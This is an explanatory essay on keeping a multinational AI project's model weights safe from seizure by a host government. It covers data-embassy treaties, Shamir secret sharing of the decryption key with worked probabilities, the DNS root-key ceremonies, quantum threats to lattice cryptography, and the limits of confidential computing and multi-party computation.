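Defenders of immunities can reply that the rules are valuable mainly because everyone can recognise a breach, and that they were never meant to hold off an army. If soldiers enter an inviolable site without permission, the other members know at once that the host has broken its promise. A government that sends soldiers into a company's data centre can call this law enforcement, and foreign governments may spend weeks arguing about domestic law. Members can agree years beforehand on how to respond to a breach, such as by ending chip exports, so that nobody has to wait for a court.

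Even without such an agreement, other states would trust the host less as a home for future organisations, and its own officials might resign or object. The American decision not to appeal in 1988 suggests that such consequences can influence a government that has little to gain. They would probably do less to restrain a government that expected the model to give it a lasting lead over every country that might complain.

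Open breaches also tend to follow warnings. More than a year passed between the first Israeli laws against UNRWA and the demolition of its headquarters. UNRWA could not move its buildings, but an AI organisation with that much time could move its weights abroad and delete the local copies. A government that understood this would avoid passing a law first. It could issue a secret order or send officers in overnight. Its judges might later find that it had acted without the legislature's authority, and could then return the organisation's buildings, but by then the government would have copied the weights.

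## Data embassies: immunity for servers on foreign soil

A data embassy is a set of servers that holds one state's data on another state's soil. The guest state controls the servers, and the host state promises not to enter or search them. This is the closest existing arrangement to an immune AI data centre. Estonia set up the first one in Luxembourg, under an agreement that the two prime ministers signed on 20 June 2017. It wanted copies of its data that it could still use if it lost its own data centres. Estonia has no paper originals of its laws or land register, and cyberattacks in 2007 had shut down government, bank and media websites.

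The site is in Betzdorf, a small municipality. Digital Watch's *Estonia backed-up national data in its data embassy in Luxemburg* reports that the site holds ten priority databases, including those of the treasury, the pension system and the population register. The servers can also run the most important government services, according to e-Estonia's *data embassy*.

### What Luxembourg promised

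Luxembourg's bill to approve the agreement, the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation* (2017), contains the full text and the government's explanation. Luxembourg leases Estonia a dedicated space in a data centre, and Estonia owns the equipment inside. The space is "exempt from search, requisition, attachment or execution", so neither the police nor a creditor with a court order can take anything from it. No Luxembourg official, including a soldier or a judge, may enter without the approval of Estonia's authorised representative.

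Everything Estonia stores in its data embassy counts as part of its state archives and has the same exemptions. This avoids an argument about whether a database is a document, a question the UN's 1946 convention leaves open.

The agreement requires Luxembourg to give Estonia's representative access, but does not specify who holds the door keys. Estonia may use any encryption and does not have to give Luxembourg the encryption keys. If Estonia had encrypted the disks and kept the encryption keys elsewhere, an official who broke in would be unable to read the data. But a server normally has to decrypt data to work on it, so this protection is weaker for live services than for stored copies.

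In a fire or another emergency that needs immediate action and could endanger safety, Luxembourg may presume that Estonia consents to entry. This exception is narrower than the one in CERN's agreement with Switzerland because it does not mention national security. However, the officials on the scene decide whether there is an emergency, and the text does not require them to report what they did inside.

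The arbitration clause is better than CERN's. If either side fails to appoint an arbitrator within three months, the other can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint one. The United States could not have blocked arbitration over the PLO's office under a clause like this.

Either state can end the agreement with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg may then hand the data and equipment only to Estonia's authorised representative. If it cannot identify one, it must protect them as it would its own archives until a legal representative of Estonia can take them. This clause may be meant for a case where Estonia is occupied and has a government in exile. Luxembourg would then have to judge who represented Estonia. An AI project could face the same difficulty if rival boards claimed its weights after a coup.

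### Why diplomatic law was not enough

The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations protects embassies and their archives. The agreement is presented as following the convention's spirit, but its preamble describes the convention as "not sufficient" for hosting data. The convention covers diplomatic missions, and Jovan Kurbalija objects in Digital Watch's *Rethinking the digital embassy concept* that a server room does not represent a country or negotiate for it. Estonia could have argued that the servers held its embassy's archives, but a population register has little to do with an embassy.

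In Microsoft's article *Diplomatic immunity for data*, Laura Kask, then a legal officer in the Estonian government, said Estonia did not want to be the first to test the question in court. Ian Walden, a law professor in London, doubted in the same article that the convention's rules could be enforced. Luxembourg's government told parliament that the centre was not legally an embassy and that the convention did not apply to the agreement. It also said the agreement gave no immunity to individuals. A technician working on the servers would have no protection from a Luxembourg court unless another rule provided it.

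Monaco signed a similar agreement with Luxembourg on 15 July 2021. Ukraine is now negotiating with Luxembourg and other countries, according to Finance.ua's *Україна планує створити за кордоном дата-центр для державних даних*. Vitalii Balashov, the deputy minister in charge, said that diplomatic status would not bring the site under Ukrainian law. The Estonian agreement also leaves Luxembourg's law in place, but stops Luxembourg's officials from enforcing it inside the room.

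### Saudi Arabia's draft law

In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would go further and let foreign law apply on Saudi soil. The draft covers data centres, or separated parts of them, which it calls hubs. The word "AI" appears only in the draft's title, as the law firm CMS notes in *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025). Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes the three kinds of hub.

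| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A foreign government | An approved private operator | A company incorporated in Saudi Arabia |
| Whose data it holds | That government's own | The operator's or its customers' | The customers' |
| Whose law applies | The guest country's | The guest country's | For customers' content, that of the customer's home country |
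| Treaty with Saudi Arabia | Required | Required | Not required |
| Immunities | For staff, premises, communications and data | Possible, but the wording is unclear | None |

The private hub follows Estonia's arrangement but also applies foreign law and gives staff immunity. Saudi officials could enter only in emergencies such as a fire or a national emergency, according to *KSA* (O'Connell, 2025).

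An AI company would probably consider the extended hub first, because a private operator can run it. If the United States signed a treaty with Saudi Arabia, an American company could keep its models there under American law. This would help a company that feared the Saudi government, but not one that feared its own. A virtual hub would not put an American laboratory's weights out of the American government's reach either, because courts in a customer's home country could order the hub to hand over the customer's data, and O'Connell notes that Saudi authorities would help enforce final orders.

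The Saudi cabinet could end any of these arrangements to protect the kingdom's safety, national security and sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations with the guest country ceased. According to Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025), the treaty would set how long the privileges of private and extended hubs continued afterwards. For virtual hubs the draft sets a period of 120 days, compared with the two years Estonia would have. The law firm Reed Smith treats the 120 days as a maximum, while Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* says that the termination notice could extend that period.

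Saudi Arabia has not enacted the law, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, and an article published in August 2026 still called it a draft. Bahrain passed a narrower law in 2018 that lets approved foreign customers keep data in Bahraini cloud centres under the law of their own countries.

### A proposed common standard

Negotiating a separate treaty for each site is slow. In January 2026, at a World Economic Forum session in Davos, Switzerland's state secretary for foreign affairs, Alexandre Fasel, called for the equivalent of a "Vienna Convention for digital embassies". Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (2026) reports that he promoted Switzerland as a neutral and stable host. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, was more interested in electricity and water. He argued that a country short of either can put its data centre abroad,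 where they are plentiful.

The Forum and the consultancy Bain published a framework in May. It covers political commitment, the legal basis, data management, technical safeguards and operating rules. ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026) describes several measures that the Estonian agreement lacks. The parties would log every request for access, and an independent body such as a joint commission could review the log. They would also rehearse moving to another site, and encrypt data so that no intermediary held a key. These would be useful terms for an AI project, but the framework is advice to negotiators and does not bind governments.

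Cathy Li, who leads the Forum's AI work, said at Davos that many countries keep training at home but allow *inference*, or running a finished model, across borders. This protects training data but does less to protect the model, because the machines that run it need its weights.

### Dependence under another name

Nighat Nighat, a researcher at the Aapti Institute in Bengaluru, argues in Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* that these arrangements can make dependence look like sovereignty. A host's promise not to enter the building does not restrain the countries that supply the hardware and software inside. Microsoft helped assess the Estonian project, and Dell EMC, Ericsson and Telia supported Estonia's government cloud. Saudi Arabia's hubs would run largely on American chips and software.

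Mando Rachovitsa, a lawyer at the University of Nottingham, takes a more favourable view in a paper on the Estonian site. In the abstract, reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026), she rejects the assumption that a state can exercise digital sovereignty only on its own territory. She argues that a specially written treaty, combined with suitable technology, can let a state exercise it abroad. The paper also examines what other countries owe the site, since the treaty binds only Estonia and Luxembourg.

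Part of the disagreement is about what counts as dependence. A company that sells Estonia a server normally cannot read the data on it, whereas a company that runs a cloud service may be able to read the data or cut off access. Governments already act on this difference. Biometric Update's *From data residency to tech sovereignty* reports that the Dutch government blocked an American company, Kyndryl, from buying the cloud provider behind the national login system. Estonia owns its equipment in Luxembourg and keeps the originals of its most sensitive data at home, so it would still have them if Luxembourg broke their agreement.

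The criticism applies more strongly to an AI project, because it would depend on American-designed chips. Lawyers at Baker Botts warn in Bloomberg Law that American export controls and sanctions may complicate even ordinary data embassies.

### From records to a frontier model

Luxembourg has little reason to want Estonia's pension records. Taking them would damage its business of hosting other people's data, and the two countries are allies in the EU and NATO. No breach of the agreement is publicly known, but this is weak evidence about how a host would treat a model that could give it a military or economic lead.

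An AI company also lacks a guest state. The Estonian immunities cover things that belong to Estonia, and a private company cannot claim that its weights are state archives. A friendly government could take ownership of the weights and machines on the company's behalf, but it could then easily keep them. A treaty organisation would be safer, because several governments would share control of it. Luxembourg already hosts data centres for international organisations, and its government cited them as precedents when it presented the Estonian agreement. MacAskill's coalition could ask for similar treatment more easily than Bostrom's company.

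The host would also have more legitimate worries, because an AI model, unlike a land register, could help someone attack a hospital. The Estonian agreement forbids uses that break international law, but it gives Luxembourg no right to inspect the servers. If Luxembourg suspected a breach, it would have to negotiate or go to arbitration, unless it could call the situation an emergency. Few governments would accept those limits for a model that could write malware. The Saudi draft would let the authorities act against a virtual hub if they reasonably thought its content could harm the kingdom or any other state. A hostile official could apply that wording to almost any frontier model, so an AI agreement would need an agreed test for danger and a way for outside inspectors to check.

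AI computing needs far more electricity than storing Estonia's data, which take up terabytes and fit in a server room, according to Euronews (2019). Computer Weekly reported in 2025 that Nvidia's plans with Saudi Arabia involved several hundred thousand chips using 500 megawatts. Running constantly, they would use about 4.4 terawatt-hours a year, roughly two-thirds of Luxembourg's electricity consumption. According to Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026), the Saudi government now talks of more than 14 gigawatts of computing capacity.

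A host that supplies this much power can stop the project without entering the building. Luxembourg promised Estonia a space in full working condition, but the agreement has no separate clause on electricity. Generators could keep a server room running for days, but a 500-megawatt campus would need its own power station, and probably fuel from the host. The Forum's framework suggests temporary protections for the guest when the host's own demand surges. An AI agreement would have to specify how much power the site would keep in a shortage, and for how long.

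An AI project would also find it harder to leave. Estonia could copy its databases to another country within days and equip a new server room well before its two years' notice ran out. Replacing a large AI campus would take far longer than 120 days, and the host could refuse to let the chips leave.

The Estonian arrangement works well for one part of an AI project, storing a spare copy of the weights. An encrypted copy needs almost no space or power, and the host would gain nothing by taking it without the keys. If a state seized the main site and deleted everything there, the project's other members could recover the model from the spare copy, provided they could decrypt it without that state's help.

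## Splitting the keys to the weights among several states

A spare copy of the weights in Luxembourg is useful only to people who can decrypt it. A state that holds the only key controls the model, but giving every member state the key would let any of them take it. *Secret sharing* avoids this by turning the key into several numbers, called shares, so that a large enough group of holders can recover the key and a smaller group learns nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979, and MacAskill suggests using it, or something similar, for his coalition.

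### How to divide a key

A project would divide the key to its model in four steps.

1. A computer encrypts the weights with a long random number, the key, and the project deletes the readable copy.
2. The computer calculates the shares from the key, then deletes the key.
3. Each *custodian*, a state or body that holds one share, takes its share away and guards it.
4. When the members want to use the model, a minimum number of custodians, the *threshold*, bring their shares together. A computer recovers the key and decrypts the weights.

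Shamir's method relies on school algebra. Two points determine a straight line, but any number of lines pass through a single point. Three points determine a parabola, and a threshold of six needs a curve with powers of x up to x⁵. The method picks a random curve whose value at x = 0 is the key, and gives each custodian the curve's value at a different nonzero x.

Suppose there are five custodians, the threshold is three and the key is 7. To keep the numbers small, replace every result with its remainder after division by 13. (Real systems do the same with an enormous prime number.) The computer picks 3 and 1 at random as the other two coefficients:

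f(x) = 7 + 3x + x²

The first custodian gets f(1) = 11. The second gets f(2) = 17, which leaves a remainder of 4, and the third gets f(3) = 25, which leaves 12. The last two get 9 and 8. The first three custodians can recover the key with a fixed formula:

key = 3 × f(1) − 3 × f(2) + f(3) = 33 − 12 + 12 = 33, remainder 7

Any other three custodians can do the same with different multipliers.

If only the first two custodians meet, the formula gives them 33 − 12 + f(3), or 8 + f(3) after taking remainders. They don't know f(3), which could be any number from 0 to 12, and each possibility gives a different key, so all 13 keys are still equally likely. A faster computer would not help them work out the key from their shares, which contain no information about it. They could try every possible key on the encrypted weights, but a real key of 256 bits has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

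### Why the project splits the key and not the weights

Forethought describes encrypting the weights and distributing "parts" to the founding members. If the project cut the file into nine pieces, it would need all nine to run the model, so losing one could make the model unusable. The project could apply Shamir's method to the weights themselves, but each share would be as large as the full set of weights. Nine shares of a one-terabyte model would take up nine terabytes, and the custodians would have to send at least six shares each time they wanted to use the model. A 256-bit encryption key, by contrast, is only 32 bytes long and fits on a smart card or a sheet of paper.

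The custodians may still want pieces of the encrypted file so that nobody can destroy the only copy. In 1993 the cryptographer Hugo Krawczyk published a way to split both the key and the encrypted file. The project shares the key by Shamir's method and encodes the encrypted file so that, for example, any six of nine pieces can rebuild it. Each piece would be about a sixth of a terabyte.

### Six of nine

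Under Forethought's two-thirds rule, the threshold for nine founders would be six. The proposal adds the condition "if technically feasible". Dividing a key this way is certainly feasible, but keeping the weights secret once a computer has decrypted them is much harder.

The United States would hold 52% of the votes but only one share, the same as New Zealand. It could not decrypt the weights without five other founders. Any six of the other eight could decrypt a copy abroad without American help, and so restart the project after a seizure. Any four founders could block decryption, because only five shares would remain.

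Five of the founders belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Together they would be one share short of the threshold for decryption. The other four founders, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, would have exactly enough shares to block it. Forethought chose the Five Eyes countries because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. This should help the project keep its secrets, but it may also make it easier for the United States to collect the other members' shares.

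### The odds of a seizure

Suppose that the United States tries to collect five more shares, and that each of the other eight custodians yields with a probability of 0.2. A custodian might yield because of threats, money or simple agreement. If the eight decide independently, the chance that at least five yield is

56 × 0.2⁵ × 0.8³ + 28 × 0.2⁶ × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2⁷ × 0.8 + 0.2⁸ ≈ 1.0%

The result depends heavily on the 0.2, which is only an illustration. At 0.4 the chance rises to about 17%.

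The custodians' independence matters just as much. Suppose that Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand act as a bloc, which yields with a probability of 0.2, while the other four custodians still decide separately. If the bloc yields, the United States has five shares and needs one more. If the bloc refuses, the United States can reach only five. Its chance of getting the key is 0.2 × (1 − 0.8⁴), or about 11.8%. That is about eleven times its chance when all eight decide separately, even though no single custodian is more likely to yield.

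A higher threshold would make this harder, but the project would also be more likely to lose access to its own model. The last column of the table assumes that each of the nine custodians has an independent 0.1 probability of being unavailable, perhaps because of a war, a lost share or a change of government.

| Threshold | Host gets the key, custodians independent | Host gets the key, Five Eyes bloc | Project locked out |
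|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 5.6% | 20.1% | 0.1% |
| 6 of 9 | 1.0% | 11.8% | 0.8% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.1% | 3.6% | 5.3% |
| 8 of 9 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 22.5% |

The founders could get a better trade-off by keeping the threshold at six and also requiring shares from at least two of the four countries outside the Five Eyes. To do this, they would make the key the sum of two random numbers, share one among all nine founders with a threshold of six, and share the other among those four with a threshold of two. The bloc's chance of giving the United States the key would fall to 3.6%, the same as with a threshold of seven, but the chance of a lockout would be only about 1.0%. However, any three of those four countries could block a decryption by themselves.

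### Locked out of its own model

The 0.8% figure assumes that all nine founders want to cooperate. After an American seizure, the other eight would need six shares, and the chance of a lockout would rise to about 3.8%. The United States could also try to cause a lockout by persuading three other founders to withhold their shares. It would need five others to get the key, so dividing the key protects the project much better against theft than against a shutdown. If each of the eight had an independent 20% chance of agreeing to withhold its share, the United States would succeed about 20% of the time.

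Even experts can lock themselves out by accident. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main professional body for cryptographers, held an election in which three trustees each had part of the key to the encrypted votes, and counting the votes required all three parts. One trustee lost his, so the association had to hold the election again, and it lowered the threshold to two of three.

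A custodian can also sabotage a decryption by handing over a false share. If the second custodian in the example gave 5 instead of 4, the formula would produce a key of 4, and the others would not know who had lied. The project can guard against this with a technique from the 1980s, publishing a mathematical fingerprint of the curve when it creates the shares. Everyone can then check a share without learning the key.

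### The internet's root key

The closest working precedent is the root key of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers that computers use. A chain of digital signatures, starting with this single key, lets computers check that nobody has altered the translations. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the system, has held ceremonies for using the key since 2010, normally four times a year and on camera.

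The key sits inside tamper-resistant devices at two sites. In ICANN's original design, each site had seven volunteers known as crypto officers, and at least three had to take part before a device would sign anything. Seven other volunteers held shares for recovering a backup if the devices failed, and any five shares were enough. ICANN chose people from many countries, but both sites are in the United States, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia.

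Under that design, the officers took home keys to safe-deposit boxes, while the smart cards that activated the devices stayed in the boxes. When a lock failed on a safe at the California site in February 2020, a locksmith drilled it open, and soldiers who occupied the building could bring a locksmith too. The officers' foreign passports therefore offer limited protection against the American government. An AI project should have its custodians keep the key shares abroad, rather than just the keys to boxes that hold them.

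That April the pandemic prevented most of the officers from travelling. Several posted their box keys to ICANN's staff, who ran the ceremony while the officers watched online. The staff signed enough material for nine months instead of the usual three. A single event had made custodians on several continents unavailable at once, which would be very unlikely if failures were independent, as the calculation assumes. ICANN's solution was sensible, but it meant trusting the staff whom the officers were supposed to check. A host state planning a seizure could use a real or invented emergency to ask custodians to hand over their keys in the same way.

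A stolen root key would also be less useful than a stolen model, because network operators around the world could stop trusting the key and install a new one, although the change would be slow and break some systems. They could not take a model back from a state that had already decrypted it.

### Stray copies and new checkpoints

Dividing a key protects only the copies of the weights that the project has encrypted with it. Engineers at the companies that MacAskill's coalition hired would probably make many other copies to test the model, back it up and build cheaper versions. One such copy, forgotten on an American hard drive, would let the American government use the model without any of the nine custodians. The project could limit what leaves its network and record every copy, but no inspector could prove that there wasn't another one-terabyte file on a drive somewhere.

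The key could leak when the project creates it, because the computer that calculates the shares has the whole key. If that computer were in Virginia, the other eight governments would have to trust that nobody had recorded the key. The nine governments could avoid this by each choosing a random number and splitting it into nine shares, one for each custodian. Each custodian would then add up the nine shares it received to get its share of the key. The key would be the sum of the nine random numbers, and no computer would have held it.

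An ordinary key both encrypts and decrypts, so any computer that encrypts the model with one can also decrypt it. *Public-key encryption* avoids this by using a public key to encrypt and a private key to decrypt. The founders could create the private key in shares and give the public key to the training machines. Those machines could then encrypt new versions of the model without being able to decrypt old ones.

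The harder problem is that a model in training changes constantly. The machines regularly save a *checkpoint*, a copy of the current weights, so that they can resume after a fault. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, nearly eight times a day. Six governments could not approve every restart, so the project would have to leave the latest checkpoint readable at the training site. Near the end of training, that checkpoint is almost the finished model.

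A divided key works best for a finished model in storage. While training continues, the founders could place the machines in a country they trust more or, if it becomes practical, divide them among several countries so that no site has a complete copy of the model. They could also encrypt older checkpoints and delete the readable versions, which would at least give a thief fewer opportunities.

### Shares copied in secret

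A spy can photograph a share and leave the original in its safe, so the custodian would still think it had a veto. The thief could then collect the other shares over several years. Suppose the American intelligence services had a 5% chance each year of copying each custodian's share, independently of the others. After five years, they would have about a 1.8% chance of holding at least five of the eight foreign shares. The chance would be much higher if all the custodians bought their safes or smart cards from the same company, because one flaw could expose every share.

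The custodians can make old shares useless without changing the key. They jointly create a second random curve whose value at x = 0 is zero, and each custodian adds its value on that curve to its share. In the small example, the second curve could be 5x + 2x². The first three shares would change from 11, 4 and 12 to 5, 9 and 6. The formula gives 15 − 27 + 6 = −6, and adding 13 gives 7, the original key. But a thief who combined the old first share with the new second and third shares would get 33 − 27 + 6 = 12, the wrong key.

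If the custodians refreshed the shares every year, the thief would have to copy five foreign shares within the same year. On the same assumptions, the chance of that happening over five years is below 0.01%. The custodians would have to destroy their old shares, and nobody could be sure that every custodian had done so. Refreshing the shares also wouldn't help if the thief had already recovered the key, because the key stays the same.

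A government can get its own custodian's share more easily than any foreign spy can. If a prime minister can order an official to hand it over, only the prime minister's promise protects the share. Each state could divide its share again, perhaps among a court, a ministry and a parliamentary committee, and require two of the three to act together. A foreign government would then have to persuade more people. But the state would respond more slowly and might be unavailable more often than the 10% in the example.

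### Encryption that may weaken

Anyone who copies the encrypted weights today can store them until somebody finds a way to break the encryption. Security engineers call this "harvest now, decrypt later". Large quantum computers, which do not yet exist, could break the public-key methods that much of the internet still uses. By October 2025, most human web traffic through Cloudflare's network used encryption designed to resist quantum attacks, according to the company's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025). The threat is less serious for model weights than for diplomatic secrets, because a model decrypted in ten years will probably be obsolete, though it could still be dangerous if it could help someone make a weapon.

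Quantum computers would threaten some parts of a divided-key system more than others. Shamir's method does not depend on any problem being hard to compute, so no future computer can recover a key from too few shares. The weights would probably be encrypted with AES, the most widely used cipher for stored data, and a quantum computer would give an attacker only limited help against a 256-bit key. Public-key cryptography, which the project might use to send shares over the internet, encrypt new checkpoints or check that a request came from a custodian, is more vulnerable.

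Two American standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, are meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography, based on results from unreleased Claude models. One describes a quantum algorithm that could, for very large keys, solve some of the problems behind both standards faster than any known method. Anthropic said in a statement, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), that the method was dramatically slower than existing attacks at the key sizes used in practice.

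Outside cryptographers who had received the results two weeks earlier reached the same conclusion in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). CIRG estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few for the attack to work against the smallest versions of the standards. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) similarly reports that the attack would need more quantum bits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

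The result is important mainly because the algorithm's cost grows much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. The algorithm exploits the extra algebraic structure that makes these lattices efficient, and its cost grows roughly as n to the power log n, where n is the size of each structured component and the number of components stays fixed. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and become stronger by adding components, so this growth rate does not apply to them directly. CIRG nevertheless expects researchers to improve the attack soon, and does not know whether the improvements will threaten the standards. Keegan Ryan, of the security company Trail of Bits, writes that the work might also affect a third scheme, the signature method FN-DSA (Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*).

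None of this affects AES or Shamir's method. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes a separate attack on AES, but only on a weakened version. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and AES-256 uses fourteen. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack covers seven of AES-128's ten rounds and still needs an impractical amount of chosen data.

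The founders could avoid relying on lattices for the stored copy by delivering the shares in person. If they needed public-key encryption, they could follow CIRG's advice to combine schemes based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break all of them, and to make each scheme easy to replace. Pairing ML-KEM with an older method such as RSA would help only against an attacker without a quantum computer. Pairing it with a scheme based on error-correcting codes would be stronger, because that scheme would rely on neither lattices nor the problems that quantum computers are known to solve.

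Ryan warns that people who rush to change keys are more likely to lose their secrets through a mistake than through the new attack. If the custodians later lost confidence in a cipher, they could add a second layer of encryption to the stored weights without first decrypting them. The second layer would not protect any copy taken before it was added.

Anthropic shared drafts of its November papers with the American government and outside cryptographers. For most users this was responsible disclosure. But if a project had divided its key to restrain the American government, the same practice would give that government early notice of a weakness that the other custodians might not know about. As AI models get better at cryptography, the project's own model might find such a weakness first. The founders could require it to report any serious finding to all nine custodians at the same time.

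## Keeping weights secret while the model runs

When six custodians combine their shares, a computer decrypts the weights and loads them into its chips' memory. Chips ordinarily can't compute with encrypted numbers, so the weights stay readable while the model is answering questions, and the chips are in some state's territory. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each fits in six of Nvidia's B200 chips, and a standard server has eight. A single server that a few police officers could wheel away can therefore hold the whole running model, although unplugging it would erase the weights from its memory.

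There are three known ways to close this gap between the stored model and the running one. The project can run the model on specially protected hardware, compute on numbers that stay divided or encrypted, or put different layers of the model in different countries.

### How a machine proves what it is running

*Confidential computing* uses hardware to keep a program and its data readable only inside a protected part of the machine. The data centre's operators can start or stop the program, but they can't read its memory. Nvidia introduced this protection for AI chips with the H100. It works only with a processor that has its own protected area, such as those from Intel and AMD.

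Custodians in other countries can check such a machine through *attestation*, in which the hardware signs a report on the software it has loaded. A project with a divided key could use attestation in five steps.

1. The server loads the agreed software into its protected area, and the processor calculates a fingerprint of that software.
2. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret key that its manufacturer has certified. The AI chips sign a report on their own state.
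3. Each custodian checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it has approved.
4. If everything matches, the custodian encrypts its share so that only the protected area can read it, and sends it.
5. The protected area combines the shares, decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI chips over encrypted connections.

The custodians' computers could do all this automatically. A training machine could then encrypt each checkpoint and, after a crash, restart and get its key back within seconds, without six governments having to meet. But the custodians would be relying on the approved software. If it had a command for exporting the weights, or accepted updates that engineers in the host country could sign alone, the weights could leave even with a genuine attestation. Every custodian would need experts to inspect each new version.

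The protection slows the machine surprisingly little. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same work with the protection on and off, on a server with eight B200 chips. The protection slowed running a model by 1–3% and training by 10–13%. Badly chosen settings raised the loss to 30–40%. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025), from ETH Zurich, found a similarly modest loss of 4–8% when running models on the older H100.

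The training figure is less certain for a frontier project because nearly all of the loss came from encrypting traffic between chips. Asad and Grunseid tested only one server, while frontier training connects thousands. The hardware is fast enough today to run finished models at the frontier.

### When the host state holds the machine

Asad and Grunseid measured the overhead of the protection but did not test whether it works. In autumn 2025, other researchers published three attacks on the protection, all requiring physical access to the server. According to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), the first two worked only on servers with an older type of memory, while the third, TEE.fail, also worked on the newer type.

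Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that their equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such attacks. They obtained the secret signing key of an Intel system that still had fully trusted status, which let them sign false attestations for other computers. They also passed Nvidia's check by presenting a report from a different machine while running their own program without protection. AMD's latest server processors were vulnerable too.

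Intel has said that no update could repair the memory encryption in its current processors. Intel and AMD do not intend such products to resist physical attacks, according to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). They expect the data centre operator to keep attackers away from the machines.

False attestations are especially dangerous for a divided key. A state that could produce them could present a server in its own laboratory as a genuine one, and the custodians would send it their shares without the state having to enter the project's data centre. The custodians could reduce this risk by accepting only processors on a list, after checking where each one is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to prove that a machine is in a known data centre, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) would have an organisation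 vouch for its own machines. These checks exclude an outsider's server, but they don't help after the host state has occupied the listed data centre, because the machines are still in their listed location.

An occupier is therefore the hardest attacker for this hardware to stop. It becomes the operator, the one party the manufacturers assumed would be honest. It also has engineers, plenty of time and identical servers to practise on. The American government could also try to make Intel, AMD or Nvidia, which are all American companies, certify a fake machine as genuine.

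Sources disagree about whether an occupier would find the weights encrypted in the AI chips' memory. *CloakLM* (2026) states that they are stored there unencrypted, behind access controls, because encrypting that memory would slow every calculation too much. Asad and Grunseid describe them as encrypted. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an independent study of the H100's protection, states that Nvidia has published too little for outsiders to judge whether it can withstand attack. The memory is in the same package as the processor, which probably makes it harder to reach than the separate memory modules in the 2025 attacks, but a national laboratory can spend far more than $1,000 on the problem.

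Confidential computing is most useful against secret copying by a cloud company, a dishonest administrator or a hacker who never enters the building, and it could keep working against them for years. If a state occupied the building, confidential computing might delay it by hours if it was well prepared and by weeks or months if it wasn't, but these are guesses. The project would gain more time by cutting the power before anyone reached the machines, because the readable weights would disappear from memory and the custodians could refuse to send their shares again. But a state that had planned the operation would probably first detain the people who could cut the power.

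### Computing on divided numbers

*Secure multi-party computation* lets several computers calculate with a secret that none of them holds. It relies on secret sharing, as the divided key does, but the computers never put the shares back together. Suppose that one weight in the model is 7, that Japan and Germany each hold a share of it, and that everyone keeps only the last two digits of every result. Japan's share is a random number, 52. Germany's is 55, because 52 + 55 = 107, which ends in 07. To multiply the weight by an input of 4, each country works on its own share:

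Japan: 52 × 4 = 208, keep 08

Germany: 55 × 4 = 220, keep 20

Sum: 8 + 20 = 28 = 7 × 4

Neither country needs to see the 7. Running a language model consists mostly of multiplications and additions like these. Harder steps, such as comparing or multiplying two secret numbers, require the computers to exchange messages and use up random numbers prepared in advance.

These harder steps take most of the effort. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) split the calculation between two parties with one graphics chip each. A LLaMA model with 7 billion weights took 5.6 seconds to process 16 tokens and 8.9 seconds to process 64. A newer version with 8 billion weights took 10.6 seconds to process 64 tokens. Without dividing the calculation, one chip of the same type could do that in perhaps 10 to 20 milliseconds, the time it needs to read all the weights once or twice, so the divided calculation is roughly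 500 to 1,000 times slower. Each run also used up 69 to 160 gigabytes of single-use random material prepared in advance.

Dividing a frontier model between countries would be slower still. Ma and colleagues were mainly protecting the user's prompt, and they treat the weights as public unless they state otherwise. Their method can also work with secret weights, but that takes extra computation. Distance adds even more time. For BERT-base, a much smaller language model from 2018, they estimate that a run of 1.1 seconds would take 9.9 seconds over a connection with a 4-millisecond delay. Their formula implies about 1,100 rounds of messages, so at 100 milliseconds a round, the waiting alone would take nearly two minutes.

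A state that seized one of the two computers could not work out the weights from its shares alone, but it could still get the model by persuading the other country to hand over its shares. The security proof also assumes that both computers follow the procedure, and the state might tamper with the one it seized. Other versions are designed for participants who cheat, but they are less efficient.

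### Computing on encrypted numbers

With *homomorphic encryption*, a single computer can add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The result is also encrypted, and only someone with the key can read it.

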